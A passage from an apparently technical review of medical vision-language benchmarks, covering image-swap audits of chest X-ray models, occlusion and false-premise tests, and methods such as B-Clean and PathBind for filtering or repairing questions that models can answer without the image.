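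A stronger test keeps the question but replaces the image with one that makes a different answer correct. Gu and colleagues ran this test on 40 NEJM questions, and the audit ran it on 1,852.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

The audit covers eight systems with publicly available weights. Five are vision-language models. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose, while MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical. Two more systems, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the questions. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image model with a simple classifier for each finding, and it doesn't take the questions as input.

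The team wrote 2,548 yes/no questions. Of these, 1,852 are about whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, such as pneumothorax, and the other 696 are about whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately. Most answer keys came from software that reads radiology reports.

For each question about a finding, the team made two swaps. In the same-label swap, the new X-ray came from another patient with the same answer for that finding. In the opposite-label swap, it came from another patient with the opposite answer. The team then calculated three rates, using only questions that the system had answered correctly with the original X-ray:

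- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), which is how much more often answers change when they should than when they shouldn't.

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers after the opposite-label swap. That alone proves little, because a model that flipped a coin for every answer would change about 50%. But Qwen kept 74.3% of its correct answers after the same-label swap, while the coin-flipper would keep only half. Its premium is

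48.4 − (100 − 74.3) = 22.7,

and the coin-flipper's is 50 − (100 − 50) = 0. A model that always gives the same answer to a question also gets 0.

These are the results for all eight systems, in percent, with the premium in percentage points:

| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses the image |
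| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |

(Gemma's premium is slightly lower than the formula gives because it declined some questions, which changed the set of cases for each rate.)

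The two text-only systems could only fall into the last group, since they received no images. LLaVA-Med received the X-rays but answered "yes" regardless of which one it was given. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so its answers did not depend on the finding. The team repeated the swaps with 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from a different hospital, and each system fell into the same group as before.

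A positive premium shows that a model uses something in the image, but not necessarily the finding. Patients with fluid around the lungs are often sicker than patients without it, and their X-rays are more likely to show tubes or to come from a portable machine. A model could use these differences instead of the fluid itself. In swaps between X-rays taken from the same direction, the premium for the systems that use the image was still between 16.1 and 33.5, so direction does not explain it.

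The results also vary by finding. The four systems that use the image changed between 66.7% and 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation after the opposite-label swap. On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7%. These three seem to give nearly the same answer about atelectasis whatever the X-ray shows. Radiologists often disagree about atelectasis, so some X-rays with opposite labels may look alike, but that would hardly bring the rates so close to zero.

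### How always answering "yes" can look accurate

LLaVA-Med scored 59.7% on the questions about findings, but only because "yes" is the correct answer to about 60% of them. One part of the test has 452 questions with the location of the finding marked on the X-ray. The finding is always present in these questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on them without the X-rays, 4.5 percentage points higher than Gemma-4-26B scored with the X-rays.

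Balanced accuracy exposes such models because it gives equal weight to their scores on "yes" questions (sensitivity) and "no" questions (specificity). LLaVA-Med gets every "yes" question right and every "no" question wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50% regardless of the proportion of "yes" questions. MedGemma-27B-text had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% on all the questions about findings.

The team also compared the systems on 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray. Balanced accuracy was 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B, 61.0% for Qwen and 57.4% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, all of which use the image. These models led the text-only MedGemma-27B-text, which scored 53.0%, by only 4.4 to 10.4 points.

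Balanced accuracy can still be misleading if some findings are much more common than others. Suppose a test has 100 questions about pacemakers and other devices, 90 with the answer "yes", and 100 about pneumothorax, 10 with the answer "yes". A model that always says "yes" to devices and "no" to pneumothorax gets 90 of the 100 "yes" questions and 90 of the 100 "no" questions right. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, although it doesn't use the images. Its swap premium is 0, because changing the image never changes its answer. The audit avoids this problem in its largest set of questions by using 50 X-rays with each finding and 50 without it.

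### Covering up the finding

In a more specific test, the team covered the marked region on each of the 452 marked X-rays with a black rectangle and counted how many correct answers changed. The share that changed was 33.5% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 29.8% for Gemma and 17.5% for Qwen.

A black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray and might change an answer wherever it is, so the team also covered a region of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. Covering this other region changed 13.5% of Qwen's correct answers, only 4 percentage points fewer than covering the finding itself. The difference was 18 points for MedGemma and 20 for Gemma, which is much better evidence that these two models use the marked region.

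Even so, the models kept most of their correct answers when the finding was covered. This doesn't by itself show that they had been right for the wrong reasons, because radiologists kept most of their answers too. Two radiologists looked at covered X-rays and had to give their best judgment from what remained. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other 13.3%. On the same X-rays, the three vision-language models that use the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7% of theirs.

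The rectangles did not always hide all the evidence. Fluid in the lungs, for example, usually affects both sides. Two radiologists rated a sample of 120 marked regions. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. An answer that stays the same when a rectangle is added is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the image, and the swaps are the better test.

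High confidence did not mean that a model had used the marked region. Qwen's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 93.5% for those that didn't. Part of this gap is expected, because a less confident answer is easier to change.

### The comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists also answered 200 questions about uncovered X-rays, half of which showed the finding. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Part of the gap may come from image resolution, because the radiologists saw the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224. The radiologists' scores may also be too low, since the answer keys came from reports and the two disagreed on 19% of the questions.

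These scores give a rough idea of how high the swap premium could go. The premium equals OFR + UAR − 100, which is the same as sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 because each question has one replacement X-ray with the finding and one without. One radiologist was right about 86 of the 100 X-rays with the finding and 86 of the 100 without it, which gives 72. The other was right about 90 and 74, which gives 64. The best vision-language model had a premium of 30.9, so its answers follow the image less than half as closely as the radiologists' do, though the X-rays were somewhat different.

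The finding was present in every X-ray in a second set of 80, and the team had deliberately included many that vision-language models got wrong. Three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without the X-rays, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that LLaVA-Med was better than all three radiologists.

### A written report reduces the effect of the image

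The audit gave models only a short question with each X-ray. *ModaLens* also tests models that have a radiologist's report. MedGemma-27B answered 14 yes/no questions about each of 3,199 X-rays, then answered them again after the X-ray was replaced, usually with another of the same patient. It changed 20.94% of its answers without the report, and 4.26% with the original patient's report still in the prompt. Two Qwen3.5 models and LLaVA-NeXT also changed fewer answers when they had the report.

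The swap changed the label in only about 21% of cases, so an ideal model would change its answer about that often. MedGemma's rate of 20.94% is close, but it did not always change the right answers. In an earlier run with a slightly different prompt, when the label changed, MedGemma's preference between "yes" and "no" moved towards the new label in 65% of cases without the report and 58% with it. Chance would be about 50%.

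Even with the report, the image had some influence on the model, but usually too little to overcome the report. In the same run, the swap changed the odds the model gave to "yes" by a factor of about 1.65 or more in 32.2% of cases, but changed its answer in only 4.7%. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

### Training for correct answers

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions and gets a reward when its final answer matches the key. The reward is the same whether the model found the answer in the image or guessed it from the text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested whether this training makes models depend less on images.

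They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one that other researchers had trained on medical questions without images, and one trained on PMC-VQA with its images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. It answered each question with the correct image, with a plain gray image, and with a random image from the same benchmark.

The visual reliance score is the accuracy with the correct image minus the accuracy with the random one. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change between the two, whether or not they are correct. These are the results for PathVQA, in percent, with visual reliance in percentage points:

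| Version | Correct image | Gray image | Random image | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 48 | 62 | 0 | 42 |
| Trained on text | 56 | 52 | 65 | −9 | 46 |
| Trained with images | 60 | 48 | 56 | +4 | 32 |

The original model did equally well with the correct image and a random one, and the text-trained version did better with the random one. But with only 100 questions, none of the three visual reliance scores differs significantly from zero, so the text-trained version's score of −9 is not good evidence that correct images harm it.

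Averaged over the four benchmarks, training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% and lowered image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8%. The accuracy gain is only nine questions out of 400. In a follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) report that it isn't statistically significant. On PathVQA, accuracy fell slightly.

An answer that stays the same when the image is replaced with a random one may still depend on the image, because both images can have the same correct answer. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far in interpreting the 39.8% as meaning that the other 60.2% of answers ignore the image entirely. If the question is whether a slide shows a particular kind of tissue death, the answer for most random slides is "no". A perfect reader would change every "yes" to "no" and leave every "no" alone, so if half the original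 correct answers are "yes", a perfect reader's image sensitivity would be about 50%. The swaps in the chest X-ray audit avoid this problem because the label of the new image is known.

It is also unclear which images the models were given in the "shuffled" test. Both papers report the same accuracies, but the first describes the shuffled images as images from other questions, while the follow-up describes them as the original images cut into squares and rearranged. The model's score with no image is better evidence that the training taught it to rely on text. The follow-up reports that score as 54.8%, compared with 34.5% for the original model.

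The first paper also reports how often a model describes something it supposedly sees but gives the same answer when the image changes. This happened in 38% of the original model's responses and 43% of those from the version trained with images. In one example, the question was whether the liver was normal, and the random image was a chest X-ray. The text-trained version wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, then concluded that the liver looked normal. The version trained with images mentioned the same problem and gave no definite answer, even though it had the lower image sensitivity overall.

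In the follow-up, the researchers rewarded a model for changing its answer when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy on the four benchmarks rose by 6.7 percentage points over the original model, though the training data came from three of them. But the new model was less responsive to shuffled images, giving the same answer 69.8% of the time, up from 51.8%.

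### Noticing that a question has no answer

Some questions fail the covered-options criterion because they have no answer. A clinician would identify these questions as unanswerable, and a good model should too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such questions for *MedVIGIL* to test whether models do.

They took 300 cases from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and other public sources. Two radiologists independently wrote the answers and marked the part of each image needed to answer the question, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. They also wrote altered versions of the questions, including some with a false premise. One of these might be "How large is the pneumothorax?" for an X-ray that doesn't show one. Four of the five answer options are based on the false premise, and the fifth is a correction or a refusal to answer. Any answer other than the fifth counts as a silent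 failure.

A fourth radiologist, who had not helped to write the questions, took the same test as 16 models. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | Accuracy on original questions | Silent failures on false premises |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0 | 22.3 |
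| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3 | 62.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had similar accuracy on ordinary questions, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted false premises far more often. Such accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will notice a false premise. Many models also did worse on questions where a mistake could seriously harm a patient. Even Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 28.4% of the false premises in the highest-risk group.

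The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage. But the fifth option, which let them decline to answer, was a cue they would not have outside a multiple-choice test.

#### Hiding part of the image

Jiang and colleagues also showed models either only the marked part of the image or everything except that part. When the marked part was hidden, the correct response was to decline to answer. They subtracted the accuracy with the part hidden from the accuracy with only that part visible, and treated a large positive difference as a sign that the model uses the right part of the image.

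But a model can get a large difference by never declining. A model that ignores every image, guesses 60% of the answers correctly from the text and never declines would score 60% when only the marked part is visible. It would score 0% when that part is hidden, because only declining is then correct, so its difference would be 60 points. Among real models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest difference, at 49.5 points. The radiologist's was only 4.5 points because the radiologist usually declined when the evidence was missing.

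The same measure forms part of the benchmark's overall score. If *V* is the accuracy with only the marked part visible and *H* is the accuracy with it hidden, the "grounding" component for all the models in the main results is

½[(*V* − *H* + 50) + *H*] = ½(*V* + 50).

*H* cancels out, so this component gives no credit for declining when the evidence is hidden. The silent-failure rates do not have this problem.

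Some questions may also still be answerable when the marked region is hidden. The two radiologists in the chest X-ray audit kept 62% and 87% of their correct answers when that region was covered. In MedVIGIL, the senior radiologist was supposed to reject any case where the evidence was still visible, which should have removed some of these questions.

### Evidence from blurring and cropping

Blurring the images gives clearer evidence that models use them. Jiang and colleagues tested four models on the 300 original questions with increasing amounts of blur and finally with no image. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% with clear images to 9.1% with none, and each of the other three lost at least 40 percentage points. Blur had no effect on questions that the models could answer from the text. The 9.1% is below the 20% chance level, probably because Claude often chose the option to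 decline, which counted as wrong here. Its response still depended on whether it had an image.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* that models can use an image without being able to point to the relevant part. They asked models to draw a box around an organ or abnormality in SLAKE images, and scored each box by the area it shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging only 0.24. A box drawn in the middle of every image would have scored 0.10.

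They then cropped the images to the correct box, so that the models couldn't use the wrong region. On questions with short answers, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 66.8% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.3% to 66.8%. A model that ignored the image would have scored the same after cropping. These two were evidently using the rest of the image, or else they handle such unusual crops poorly. Some questions may also have become unanswerable. For example, a crop of only one lung may not show whether it is the left or the right.

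Other researchers measure a model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of the image. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, found that the attention of eight medical models matched the relevant region less closely in medical images than in everyday photographs. This may help explain why the models make mistakes, but attention to a region does not prove that the region affected the answer. Researchers can test for that effect directly by changing the image.

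### Which models have researchers tested?

The chest X-ray audit includes no commercial models, because the team also wanted to measure confidence, which requires access to the probabilities behind each answer. ModaLens and both papers by Zafar and colleagues also cover only open models. The newest commercial models in the other tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which none of these tests include.

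The open models in the audit are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their results are a poor guide to how the newest models would do. The swaps would be easy to repeat on a commercial model because they require only the model's answers and a set of images with known labels. The whole audit, including the covered X-rays, takes a few thousand extra questions per model.

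## Can a flawed benchmark be repaired?

A developer who finds that models can guess the answers in a benchmark can delete the faulty questions, rewrite them, or start again with new images. Deletion takes the least effort because a program can do it overnight, but it works well only if the program deletes the right questions.

### Deleting every question a model can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a deletion procedure called B-Clean:

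1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and don't tell the models that the images are missing.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, and delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Test the models with images on the questions that are left.

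They applied it to three benchmarks without the optional step. These are the models' scores with images, in percent, before and after the deletions:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

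Asadi and colleagues point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 moved from 0.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 points ahead, a lead of about ten questions that could easily be chance. The change on MMMU-Pro was larger, because GPT-5.1 lost its 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

#### Good questions deleted by luck

B-Clean treats a lucky guess the same as an answer that the text gave away. As an illustration, take 1,000 five-option questions with no textual cues at all. Three models that guess independently will each miss a given question with probability 0.8, so the chance that at least one of them gets it right is

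1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

B-Clean would delete about 488 of these questions, although all 1,000 are sound. With ten models it would delete 89% of them.

Luck seems to have played a large part in which MicroVQA questions B-Clean deleted. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335. If the models' successes had been independent of one another, B-Clean would have deleted 79% of the questions, close to the 77% it did delete. On MedXpertQA-MM the models' successes overlapped more, and B-Clean deleted 74%, compared with the 82% expected under independence.

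But luck can't be the whole explanation. Deleting questions at random would leave a representative sample of the benchmark, on which the models should still score above 60% with images. On MicroVQA they scored 15% to 23% on the questions B-Clean kept, which implies 75% to 82% on those it deleted. Either the kept questions are much harder than the deleted ones even with the image, or many of them are broken.

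A less strict rule deletes fewer questions because of lucky guesses. If two of the three guessing models had to be right, the loss would be 10.4% instead of 48.8%. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar rule, which deletes a question only if a group of models run without images averages at least two-thirds of the marks on it. Together with a second filter for questions that every model answers correctly, this rule removed 30% of 386,324 questions from 43 benchmarks, compared with about 75% for B-Clean. The procedure keeps questions that every model gets wrong, because later models may solve them. This is a good reason to keep hard questions, but it doesn't apply to questions with a wrong answer key, because a better model would still be marked wrong for the correct answer.

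Deletion also changes what the benchmark covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warned that choosing questions because a model fails them does not guarantee a valid test, and can leave out whole skills that the model already has. In medicine, the easiest cases to guess from the text are often the typical ones, such as a pneumothorax after a needle biopsy. A benchmark without them may consist mostly of unusual cases, and a good score on those would not show that a model can read the typical ones.

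### PathBind's two rounds of filtering

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, used a less strict filter and then had pathologists review the results. Their benchmark, PathBind, has a main set of 1,500 questions from five public sources, including PathVQA and PathMMU.

The PathBind team started with 13,139 questions. They first deleted those that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly from the text alone, which left 8,590. Five other language models then answered the remaining questions from the text alone, and the team deleted those that at least three of the five got right, which left 6,356. If all seven models had been guessing, the two rounds would have deleted about 16% of sound four-option questions and 62.5% of sound yes/no questions. Chance level is 50% on two of the five sources, so the filter probably removed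 many good questions from those two.

Two pathologists then reviewed the 6,356 questions independently, and a senior colleague helped settle disagreements. They excluded 2,125 because they repeated other questions or templates, 130 because text in the image gave a clue, 129 because the image had several panels, and 126 because the question was not specific enough. Another 55 had an uninformative image or one that didn't match the question. None of the listed reasons was a wrong answer key. They ranked the remaining 3,791 by quality and chose the best 1,500, with 250 for each of six skills, such as recognizing tissue or interpreting stains.

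After these repairs, GPT-5.4 still answered 49.8% of the main set correctly without images and Gemini 3 Pro 55.1%, compared with 25% for chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to partial clues in the terminology and answer options, which is probably part of the explanation. But the first round deleted every question that both models got right, so at most one of them should be right on any remaining question. Their scores should therefore add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 104.9%. Either the models gave different answers when the team ran them again, or something about the questions or prompts had changed in the meantime. If the answers vary that much, a filter based on one run per model misses many guessable questions.

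The filtering and review made images matter more for the smaller open models. Adding the image raised the accuracy of PathGen-LLaVA, a pathology model, by 16.9 points across PathBind's two question sets, compared with 9.8 on the original benchmarks. For Gemini 3 Pro, however, the gain from adding the image was smaller on the filtered public questions (18.3 points) than on the original benchmarks (22.5 points).

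#### Questions from a private atlas

PathBind also has 600 questions about images from a private teaching atlas. GPT-5.4 drafted 900 questions, and the pathologists removed those that were ambiguous, gave away the answer in the text, or were not well enough supported by the image. They added context, such as the organ, where a diagnosis would otherwise have been unclear.

The atlas questions were new, so models could not have memorized them. Without images, GPT-5.4 still scored 50.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 53.2%, about the same as on the public questions. GPT-5.4 had drafted the questions, but this gave it no obvious advantage. Without images, both models scored above 60% on questions about where structures lie in the tissue, but only 31% and 37% on questions about the diagnosis. Using private images prevents memorization but does not remove clues in the wording. Zhang and colleagues have since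 released the questions to researchers who apply for access, so future models may have seen them.

### The MedQA-MM subset and scores below chance

Wang and colleagues combined deletion with rewriting. They took 4,432 questions from MedXpertQA-MM, MedThinkVQA and the medical part of MMMU, and scored them for difficulty and for how much they depend on the image. They then filtered out or repaired questions with known cues, and dropped those in which a visible medical device gave the answer away. The resulting MedQA-MM subset has 1,000 questions. These are the average scores on it:

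| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, stem and options | 26.59% |
| Image and options | 28.47% |
| Stem and options | 5.21% |
| Options only | 12.33% |

A model that got no help from the text and picked at random would score about 20%, so something else must be lowering the score to 5.21%. The low score therefore does not prove that the text no longer helps.

The most likely reason is how the questions were chosen. Suppose again that three models guess on 1,000 questions without cues, and that each model always gives the same answer to the same question. B-Clean keeps only the 512 questions that all three missed, so all three will score 0% on them without images. A fourth model that guesses on the same 512 questions will score 20%. It is no better at exploiting the text than the first three, but its answers weren't used to choose the questions.

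Wang and colleagues' selection for difficulty could have the same effect, although some models may also have refused to answer without an image. A newer model could therefore score 20% on the subset from the text alone without finding any new cues. Asadi and colleagues similarly warn that B-Clean scores are meant only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The cleaning would not have removed questions that another model gets right through its own lucky guesses and shortcuts, so that model's score would be inflated.

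Even with everything supplied, the models scored only slightly above chance on the MedQA-MM subset, and they did a little better without the stem. To find out why removing the stem helped, Wang and colleagues checked 300 wrong answers. A language model judged that in 32 of them the stem had led the tested model away from decisive evidence in the image. Experts reviewed 100 of the 300 and agreed with its judgment 92% of the time. Misleading stems may explain some of the difference, but most of the errors had another cause.

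### How filtering can concentrate broken questions

A model that reasons sensibly from the text will rarely choose an answer that the key wrongly marks as correct, so the filter tends to keep questions with wrong keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the filter keeps 90% of these but only 25% of the 950 sound ones. The filtered benchmark then contains 45 questions with wrong keys and about 237 sound ones. The share with wrong keys has risen from 5% to about 16%.

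Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses this as

θ = π*c*/*f*,

where π is the share of wrong answers before filtering, *c* is the share of those that survive, and *f* is the share of all questions that survive. Here that gives 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.2825 ≈ 0.16. The 90% and 25% are invented, but Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs whose labels people have checked twice. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of the main image classifiers got wrong, the figure was 61%.

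The same thing happened with questions about photographs. In a dataset called VQA v2, ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. For 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the people had given that answer. Among the questions that six vision-language models all failed, the share was 66%. However, Guo's models had the images. Keeping only the questions that models fail without the image should concentrate errors less, because this also keeps good questions that need the image.

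*From Small to Large* describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked written medical questions, including 94 that all twelve models had missed and for which at least eight had chosen the same alternative answer. Claude judged the answer key or the question to be faulty in 59 of the 94, but clinicians have not yet confirmed this.

Three medical reviewers classified 70 wrong answers from a development sample of the MedQA-MM subset. They attributed 29 to a fault in the question or its data, 21 to faulty reasoning and 15 to misreading the image. Wang and colleagues do not treat these counts as an estimate for the whole subset, but it is a bad sign that faulty questions or data were the most common explanation for errors on a benchmark designed to be clean.

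The concentration of errors is avoidable. AdVQA, another set of questions about photographs, contains only questions that had fooled a model, but its developers had people remove the invalid ones. 10.5% of its answers were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2.

#### Weak vision or broken questions in MicroVQA?

The 240 questions left in MicroVQA have five options each, so scores of 15% to 23% are close to chance. The models may be unable to read these microscope images, or they may stick to wrong answers they had already inferred from the text. Or many of the questions may be defective.

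Suppose a model can answer 60% of the sound questions and none of the broken ones. It would score 20% on the 240 questions if 160 of them were broken. Those 160 would be about 15% of the original benchmark, which is a high error rate for an expert-level test but not an absurd one. Of the 1,042 original questions, 392 are about perception, 420 ask for a hypothesis, and 230 ask which experiment to do next. Without seeing the answer options, a biologist could often defend several experiments.

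Testing more models would not show whether the answer key is wrong. If five strong models all choose B and the key is D, the models may share a misreading or the key may be wrong, and the scores are the same either way. Asking models to judge the key has the same weakness. In one of Guo's tests, a person found wrong labels on 14 of 140 photographs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol jointly identified only one of the 14.

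Only people who can read the images can distinguish between the two explanations. They would need to answer the questions without seeing the key, then compare their answers with it. Three experts spending five minutes on each of the 240 questions would need 60 hours in total, a modest amount of work to learn how to interpret the scores of 15% to 23%.

### Alternatives to deletion

**Rewriting the options** keeps the image and the case, which matters because good medical cases are scarce. The matched edits to option length and wording show that rewriting can weaken a cue. But it can't correct a wrong answer key or remove a giveaway in the stem, and the stem was the larger problem in Wang and colleagues' audit. Text in the image that gives away the answer is even harder to fix. Editing the image could repair only 15 of the 65 questions with this problem.

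**Making the questions open-ended** removes every cue in the options. It also removes most lucky guesses, so a filter like B-Clean would delete far fewer sound questions. But it works only for questions that meet the covered-options criterion, and free text is harder to grade than a letter choice. It also does not remove any giveaway in the stem.

New or private images are the best protection against memorization. Asadi and colleagues argue for benchmarks that stay private or change regularly, because anything public eventually ends up in training data. But hospitals then have to protect patient privacy, and outside researchers can't inspect private questions for faults. PathBind's atlas questions and the private oncology questions show that new questions can be just as easy to guess.

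Automation reduces the work of writing new questions. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one model to write five-option questions from journal figures and another to check them, including whether exactly one option was correct. Of 23,635 questions, 22,903 passed this and six other basic conditions, and 13,087 also met a stricter cutoff on a quality score. The questions were for training models, where a few bad ones do less harm than in a test. As in *OpenMedReason*, the checking model also saw the caption, so it could fail to notice that a question can't be answered without it. Checks like these can discard obvious failures before a clinician reviews the questions, but they can't replace that review.

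**Pairing images with opposite answers** deals with textual shortcuts most directly, because it builds the image-swap test into the benchmark. The developer asks the same question about both images and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that answers from the text alone gets no credit, and one that guesses at random between the two answers gets 25%. This also works for multiple-choice questions if the correct option changes with the image.

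A suitable second image is hard to find. It must fit the same question stem, have one clear answer, and differ from the first image only in relevant ways. Guo reports that about 40% of the candidate pairs for NaturalBench, a set of paired questions about ordinary photographs, were discarded because one caption could describe both pictures. Medical pairs are likely to be harder to find, since two scans can look alike even when the diagnoses differ. Some questions, particularly about rare diseases, may have no suitable second image.

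### A checking sequence

A benchmark needs both clinician review and model tests, and their order affects how much work is needed. The covered-options criterion doesn't depend on the distractors, so the clinicians' verdict still holds if the developer later rewrites them. This is a good reason for clinicians to check the questions before the developer fixes the options.

For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, with three minutes for each blind attempt, the sequence could look like this. The times are rough assumptions.

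1. **Screen the text.** Software or a language model looks for duplicates, keys that don't fit the question, and stems such as "Which of the following is true?" This costs little beyond a few hours for someone to read what it finds.

2. **Have clinicians attempt the questions blind.** Three specialists answer each question before they see the key or the options. This takes 150 hours and is the most expensive step. Using one specialist, and calling in two more only when the first disagrees with the key, would take about 75 hours if a quarter of the questions needed them. The cheaper version misses more ambiguous questions, because a single reader choosing between two equally good answers will match the key half the time.

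3. **Test models without the image.** Five models answer each sound question three times from the text and three times from the options alone, without being warned that anything is missing. That is 30,000 short model calls and almost no human time. The developer flags a question if at least three of the five models usually get it right. Even with one run per model, luck would flag only about 6% of five-option questions, compared with 67% if one correct model were enough.

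4. **Repair the flagged questions.** A clinician rewrites the distractors, shortens the stem or finds a paired image. At ten minutes each, 300 questions would take 50 hours, and pairs would take longer. If only the distractors change, a second clinician just has to confirm that none of them is also correct. If the stem changes, the question goes back to step 2, because removing the patient's history can leave several defensible answers. All repaired questions go through step 3 again.

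5. **Test new models with the right image and with a swapped one.** These should be models that played no part in choosing the questions. The model calls are cheap, but someone has to find replacement images and confirm their answers. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the scores with parts of the input removed next to the ordinary score, along with a record of which questions were edited and who checked them.

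6. **Repeat the model tests when stronger models appear.** Clinicians then look again at any question that all the best models miss. If there are 50 of these, three specialists need seven or eight hours.

A team repairing an old benchmark on a small budget could do step 3 first and have clinicians review only the questions that pass. PathBind's developers worked roughly in this order, and still needed two pathologists to review 6,356 questions each, which at a minute per question is a total of more than 200 hours. Working in this order reduces the time clinicians spend on review, but it discards questions that better distractors might have fixed.
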